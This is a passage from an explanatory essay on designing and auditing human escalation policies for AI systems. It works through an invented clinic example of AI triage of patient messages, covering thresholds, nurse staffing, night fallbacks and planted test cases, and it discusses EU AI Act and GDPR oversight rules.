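The panel handles only five screenshots a day, while the network's ordinary reviewers handle 3,000 posts. Suppose 300 of those posts resemble "Friday. You'll regret it." and no rule covers them. Two of the five reviewers on duty would remove such a post and three would leave it up. If the network assigns posts at random, about 120 come down and 180 stay up, for no reason a user could discover. Two people who write the same words have a 48 percent chance of getting different results. At this volume, leaving the question open seems arbitrary, even if every reviewer is conscientious.

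The best reply is that thousands of cases usually raise far fewer questions. A panel of three could spend 20 minutes on each of 30 such posts, which would take 30 hours of work. It could then issue a rule, for example that these posts stay up unless the recipient is afraid or the earlier messages contain a threat. Deliberating over all 300 in the same way would take 300 hours of work every day. The network needs to notice when a question keeps coming back, but it doesn't need to foresee the question or settle it before launch. Because past decisions must guide later ones, the most frequent questions get rules first, and reviewers use their judgement on posts that the rules don't fit.

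This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Somebody has to decide which posts are similar, and a chilli joke and a real threat can contain the same words. A rule can also replace inconsistent mistakes with consistent ones. When reviewers disagree about a phrase from a particular dialect, its speakers lose some of the posts that use it, but they lose all of those posts if a rule wrongly classes the phrase as a violation. The panel should therefore keep reviewing a random sample of posts that the rule already covers, and it needs the power to change the rule, as OpenAI changed its criteria for telling the police about violent users.

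## Writing and checking an escalation policy

Whoever drafts an escalation policy should take its decisions in order, because each one limits the next. The threshold determines how many cases reach a person, which determines how many reviewers the organisation needs, and a shortage of reviewers hands cases to the fallback. One workable order is:

1. Name the harms on each side and who suffers them.
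2. Set the threshold and write down the cost ratio it implies.
3. Name the reviewer and what they may do without asking anyone.
4. Set the deadline, the staffing and the fallback together.
5. Record the reasons.
6. Fix who may change each setting.

In this invented example, a group of clinics uses an AI assistant to handle 1,000 patient messages a day about rashes, test results and side effects. The assistant estimates the chance that each patient needs same-day care. If the estimate is at least 2 percent, it passes the message to a nurse. Otherwise it replies by itself.

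### Naming the harms

If the assistant answers an urgent message alone, a sick patient may get care a day late. If it escalates a harmless one, the patient waits for a reply that could have come at once, and a nurse spends time on it. The clinics should write down what the nurses would otherwise be doing, which here is answering calls from other patients, so that nurse time isn't counted only as money. Staff may also have to handle some escalated messages in the evening. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* cites figures that put clinicians' inbox time at 50 minutes a day, 37 percent of it outside working hours.

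Publishing such a list may make people angry, because it shows that the clinics let some urgent messages go unread to save labour, a taboo trade-off. Utah's experience suggests that part of the anger comes from being left out. In its letter about AI prescription renewals, the Utah Medical Licensing Board warned against letting financial motives override patient safety, but also asked for medical professionals to review such proposals before they take effect and offered to work with the state. The clinics could show their list to nurses and a panel of patients before launch. Some patients will still say that a nurse should read every message, and the clinics can then explain which callers would wait longer as a result.

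### Setting the threshold

An escalation threshold of 2 percent implies that one missed urgent case is as bad as 50 reviews, under the basic rule for thresholds and assuming the nurse makes no mistakes. The table compares this threshold with a lower one, assuming a review takes four minutes.

| | Escalate at 2% | Escalate at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a nurse reads each day | 150 | 260 |
| Nurse time | 10 hours | 17.3 hours |
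| Urgent cases the assistant answers alone | About 3 | About 1.5 |
| Implied cost of one missed urgent case | 50 reviews | 100 reviews |

The 110 extra messages have an average risk of 1.5 percent, so they should contain about 1.65 urgent cases. Reading them takes 440 minutes, or about 267 minutes (67 reviews) for each urgent case found. That is worthwhile if missing an urgent case is as bad as 100 reviews, but not if it is as bad as 50.

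Few people have a view on whether a missed case is worth 50 reviews or 100, but they can compare the reviews with the phone calls nurses could answer in the same time. Suppose a call takes eight minutes and 4 percent of callers need same-day care. Nurses then find one urgent caller for every 200 minutes on the phone, which is how long 50 reviews take. Under the lower threshold, they would find 1.65 more urgent cases among the messages but miss 2.2 among the 55 callers they no longer had time to answer. With this number of nurses, 2 percent is the better threshold. If the clinics hired enough nurses to do the extra reviews and still answer every call, the lower threshold would cost only money, and the clinics would have to decide how much to pay to avoid a missed case.

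A 2 percent threshold implies 50 reviews per urgent case, whether or not anyone writes the figure down. Some clinicians will object that the figure is falsely precise, and the risk estimates are uncertain, since nobody can be sure that the 110 messages average 1.5 percent rather than 1.2. The policy can give a range instead. If the assistant is well calibrated, all 110 messages have a risk between 1 and 2 percent, so finding an urgent case among them takes 200 to 400 nurse-minutes on average. A clinic should lower the threshold if it would spend 400 minutes to find one, and keep it if it would not spend 200. If its limit falls in between, the policy can say that the decision was close.

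Real clinics would probably face a harsher choice. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI set-ups on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians judged 8.2 percent of the messages hazardous. One policy sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to clinicians and missed 12 hazards, and another sent 878 and missed 5. No set-up was accurate enough to work without clinicians. The general-purpose language models returned only a yes or a no, so a clinic using one this way would have no threshold to adjust.

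### Naming the reviewer

Suppose the 150 escalated messages contain 12 urgent cases. A medical assistant needs three minutes per message and recognises 75 percent of the urgent cases. A nurse needs four minutes and recognises 90 percent, and a doctor needs four and recognises 95 percent.

| Reviewer | Time per day | Urgent cases overlooked | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical assistant | 7.5 hours | 3 | The urgent patients |
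| Nurse | 10 hours | 1.2 | Callers who wait on the phone |
| Doctor | 10 hours | 0.6 | Patients who lose 40 fifteen-minute appointments |

Replacing the nurse with a doctor would catch 0.6 more urgent cases a day, but the clinics would lose 40 appointments. Keeping the nurse and lowering the threshold would catch about 1.5 more. So if the clinics have extra money for message safety, spending it on nurses would probably do more good.

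The policy also has to list what the reviewer may do to settle a case, such as booking a same-day visit or calling an ambulance. If a nurse can only forward the case to a doctor, the patient has to wait again. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes nurses at an American cancer clinic who handle patients' messages. One complained that many questions were beyond what nurses may address, "yet we're the ones assigned to address everything that comes in." A policy that named only "a nurse" would look complete but still leave those patients waiting for somebody else.

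### Setting the deadline, staffing and fallback

With a four-hour deadline for same-day care, a patient who writes at 3 p.m. might not hear back until 7 p.m., when the clinics have closed. The delay mostly affects people who can write only late in the day. The clinics therefore choose a one-hour deadline and have to work out whether they can meet it.

The nurses work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., when 130 of the 150 escalated messages arrive. One nurse could read them all, since 13 messages an hour take 52 minutes, but messages come in bunches. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 26 minutes, with about 12 percent of patients waiting longer than an hour. A second nurse would cut the average wait to about a minute, but each nurse would be idle for more than half the day unless they could also take calls.

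Staffing can also reverse the effect of lowering a threshold. If the clinics lowered theirs to 1 percent but kept one nurse, about 225 messages would arrive during the day and the nurse could read 150. If the nurse read them in order of arrival, 75 would be unread at closing time, including about four urgent cases. The lower threshold would have added only 1.4 urgent cases to the daytime queue, so the clinics would reach fewer sick patients in time despite appearing more cautious. Reading the riskiest messages first would avoid this, but the nurse would get through only 20 of the added messages, so the threshold would in practice be close to 2 percent again.

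The other 20 messages arrive at night and contain about 1.6 urgent cases. The fallback decides what happens to them.

| Fallback at night | Result | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own reply goes out | Urgent patients may get false reassurance | Those patients |
| The message waits until morning | Urgent patients wait up to 14 hours | Those patients |
| The assistant sends everyone to an emergency department | About 18 people go unnecessarily | Those people, and others waiting there |
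| A night nurse reads the message | 80 minutes of reading | The nurse and the clinics' budget |

A night nurse with no other work would use 840 paid minutes, or 525 for each urgent case. An existing out-of-hours phone service could handle the messages in 80 minutes, or 50 for each urgent case. That is a much better use of time than lowering the daytime threshold, which needs 267 minutes for each urgent case. Drafters who set the threshold first and treat the fallback as a technical detail would probably miss this.

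### Recording the reasons and who may change them

The clinics' policy now fits on one page.

| Setting | Choice | Reason | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2% | Below this, nurses find more urgent patients on the phone | Medical director, after asking nurses and the patient panel |
| Reviewer | Nurse who can book visits and call an ambulance | Doctors would lose 40 appointments a day | Medical director |
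| Information | The whole conversation and the patient's record | A single message often lacks context | Head nurse |
| Deadline | One hour in the daytime | Most patients can still get a visit that day | Head nurse, but only to shorten it |
| Fallback | Out-of-hours phone service | 50 nurse-minutes per urgent case | Medical director |

The policy should treat an update to the assistant's model as a change of threshold, because a new model may give the same message a different score. Temporary changes, such as those made during a flu outbreak, should expire automatically after a day or two. Otherwise an emergency setting can become permanent without anyone deciding to keep it.

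Utah's agreement with Doctronic is one of the few published policies that state criteria for escalation. It also specifies who controls the standard. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the Office and the relevant regulator must approve them, and the state publishes the result. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI does not clear are offered a free video visit with a physician. Healthesystems explains that Doctronic must also report every month which renewals the AI accepted or refused and what the supervising physician decided, so the state can see where the AI and the physician disagree.

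A written policy would record the clinics' reasons for their threshold, but a lawyer might advise against writing one. If a patient died after a missed message, the family's lawyer could show the court a document in which the clinics accept about three unread urgent cases a day. Even without that document, the threshold would be in the software, an expert could work out from the logs what it implied, and the clinics would still have to explain the number. Publishing may also hurt a clinic whose competitors publish nothing, even if their thresholds are worse. Governments can reduce this disadvantage by offering something in return. Utah can waive some regulations for companies that test AI, and KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that each company must submit a safety plan.

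Patients might also exploit a published policy, for example by mentioning chest pain to get a nurse's attention. If 40 patients a day did this, they would take up 160 minutes of the nurses' time. Like the social network, the clinics can keep private which words raise the score and publish the rest of the policy. They can also add a button for requesting a nurse, as Utah lets patients and pharmacists request a physician. Forty requests would still take 160 minutes, but the nurses would be reading honest descriptions of symptoms.

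### Checking a policy already in use

Most organisations already have a policy and need to find out what it does. An auditor can find the threshold in the clinics' logs, and a nurse can check whether the assistant's scores are accurate by reading a sample of the messages it answered alone. Finding ten urgent cases would take about 180 hours of reading with a random sample, but about 44 hours if the nurse sampled only messages with scores between 1 and 2 percent. If 4 percent of patients with scores near 2 percent turned out to need same-day care, the threshold would treat missing an urgent patient as only as bad as 25 unnecessary reviews, not 50. The auditor should then ask the medical director to sign a statement accepting that ratio. If the director refuses, either the threshold is wrong or nobody chose it.

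The same check works on published research. Basu and colleagues say one of their tools penalises a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. Moving from their policy with 729 alerts to the one with 878 adds about 20 false alarms for each extra hazard caught, so the second policy is better by that ratio. Reading the remaining 122 messages as well would add about 23 false alarms per hazard, still below 25. By the researchers' own ratio, clinicians should read every message, and the screening would save no work. The margin is too small to be sure of, because it depends on only ten hazards, but a clinic considering the tool would want to know this.

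Auditors can also give several nurses the same messages and measure how well they agree, as the social network could do with its moderators. In the Medicaid study, three physicians judging which messages were hazardous scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the clinics' nurses scored 0.4, they would need clearer instructions. A high score would not prove the nurses right, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

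Messages with known answers can reveal shared mistakes. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately proposes something wrong, such as an unsuitable dose of insulin, to test whether the doctor notices. AESIA wants this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm somebody. Adding an invented patient to the real queue is safer, provided that someone stops the nurse from sending an ambulance. A short test gives only an imprecise estimate, though. A nurse who misses 2 of 20 planted cases might have a true error rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

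The planted messages should come from old cases, with names and details changed, because doctors don't write the way patients do. Basu and colleagues gave the model Claude Opus 4.7 similar labelled examples to consult. It then found all 27 hazards in messages written by doctors, but only 22 percent of the hazards in real patients' messages. A clinic that had tested the model only on the doctors' messages would have concluded that it missed almost no hazards.

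To rehearse a surge, the clinics could replay a day's messages at double speed. One nurse would receive 26 an hour and read 15, leaving 110 unread after ten hours. The rehearsal would show whether the phone service could take them and whether anyone has the authority to call in another nurse. (The blackout in San Francisco showed what can happen when a company finds this out on the day.)

Counting the cases that time out is easier and may be more revealing. If 30 of the 150 messages pass the deadline every day, the fallback decides a fifth of the hard cases, and it is false to claim that a nurse reviews those. Breaking the count down by hour would show which patients are affected. The clinics should publish this count, unlike the robotaxi companies that refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

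The last check is to compare groups of patients, as *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* does. It uses 3.5 million messages to one hospital system to study who gets a reply within one business day and within three. The clinics could compare waits after a week or two, because every escalated message has a wait to measure. Comparing missed urgent cases takes far longer. Basu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about groups with fewer than 30 hazards. If the clinics receive about 15 urgent messages a day, a language group that sends 2 percent of them would take 100 days to reach 30, even if the clinics identified every urgent case.

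### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

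This article sets no threshold, deadline, staffing level or fallback for the clinics. They could give a nurse an override button, train the nurse to distrust the assistant and then send the nurse 400 messages a day. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "effective" oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Workload is part of that context, and it is set by the clinics rather than the company that sold them the assistant.

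These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those products include medical devices, so the later date may apply to the clinics' assistant. But Annex III also covers emergency patient triage, so the clinics would be wise to get legal advice before relying on the extra eight months.

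A draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, may fill some of the gaps. Its contents list includes clauses on reaction time, overload, cases where nobody can intervene in time, and testing for over-reliance. Consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. Companies that follow a standard the EU has officially adopted can presume they comply with the matching part of the law, but by October only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. Patients may struggle to use the oversight standard to dispute a policy, since DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft.

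Regulators also have to decide how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The clinics could pass a checklist by installing the override button, but only an experiment, such as planting cases with known answers, would show whether the nurse uses it when necessary.

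AESIA's guide goes further than the Act by usually recommending that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. For the clinics, this would mean 1,000 reviews a day, or 67 nurse-hours. They would have to hire several more nurses or approve each reply in a few seconds, and the experiment with AI agents' permission prompts suggests that such quick approvals would catch little. An escalation policy that sends 150 messages to an attentive nurse might protect patients better than sending every message to an exhausted one, although it fits the guide less well.

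### What the GDPR adds

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

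This rule can still apply when a person is added to the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had judged her, it gave her the score and a broad description of its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU feared a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to explain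 it.

The judgment concerns two separate companies, but its reasoning may also matter for a reviewer inside one organisation. If the assistant proposed "not urgent" and the nurse agreed almost every time, a patient could argue that the assistant had made the decision. A high rate of agreement would not settle this, since the assistant might be right. Planted cases with wrong proposals would provide better evidence, because a nurse who rejects them is evidently making decisions.

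The clinics have a more immediate problem with the 850 messages that no nurse reads. If telling patients they don't need to be seen counts as a decision with significant effects, it falls under Article 22, and the rules for health data are stricter. The clinics would need the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. They could ask for consent when patients sign up and offer a nurse to anyone who refuses, but this would add to the 150 messages that nurses already read each day.

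Patients subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The clinics' one-page policy would be a good start. But Article 22 does not specify how quickly a person must intervene, what that person must read, or what happens to the patient in the meantime.
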